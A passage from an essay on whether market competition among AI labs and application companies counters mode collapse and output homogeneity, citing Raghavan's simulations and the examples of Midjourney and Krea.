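In a second test, four image models drew app icons, and the customer chose the picture closest to the icon they had in mind. The model that was most accurate on its own didn't take the whole market, and the pictures became more varied as more producers competed.

These results give a company a reason to build a distinctive model even if most people wouldn't choose it first. A lab could build one for the same reason, so the results don't favour application companies in particular. They also depend on conditions that may not hold.

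Producers have to lose something when their work resembles other people's. Raghavan mentions teachers who use AI to write homework problems. They lose nothing if their problems match another teacher's, at least until somebody posts the solutions online. Producers must also react to the similarity, as the simulated players did by choosing the best response to everyone else. The students who built websites could not see how common their design was.

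Switching between tools also helps only if the tools differ. Raghavan tried 11 prompts at three temperatures on each language model and found that the rankings of answers varied much less between prompts than between models. If today's leading models mostly agree on their first few choices, switching between them adds less variety. But methods such as choosing a brief at random can get more variety out of one model than Raghavan's assumptions allow, so competing companies may have more room to differ than the theory suggests.

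Finally, the calculation includes only producers and their customers. Other people may benefit from a varied culture without paying for it. Raghavan gives the example of AI developers, who depend on varied public data and pay nothing to many of the people who created it. If those benefits count, the market falls further short.

### Companies that do both

Midjourney and Krea train their own models and sell them in their own products, so they control training as a lab does and can see how people use their products as an application company can. If that combination were enough to fix mode collapse, both should offer unusual variety.

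Midjourney has its users' votes between pairs of pictures, and some of its researchers helped develop the training method that gives extra weight to unusual stories. Yet it still has one of the most recognisable house styles of any image generator. Its customers may want that style, but the example shows that a company can have all the advantages cited in this argument and use them to refine a single style.

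Krea first used the same advantages to give FLUX.1 Krea a single aesthetic, then to aim for many looks with Krea 2. Krea 2 needed a wide range because its customers look at many pictures before choosing one. A lab with such customers would have the same reason to offer that range, but an application company whose customers want a single dependable picture would not.
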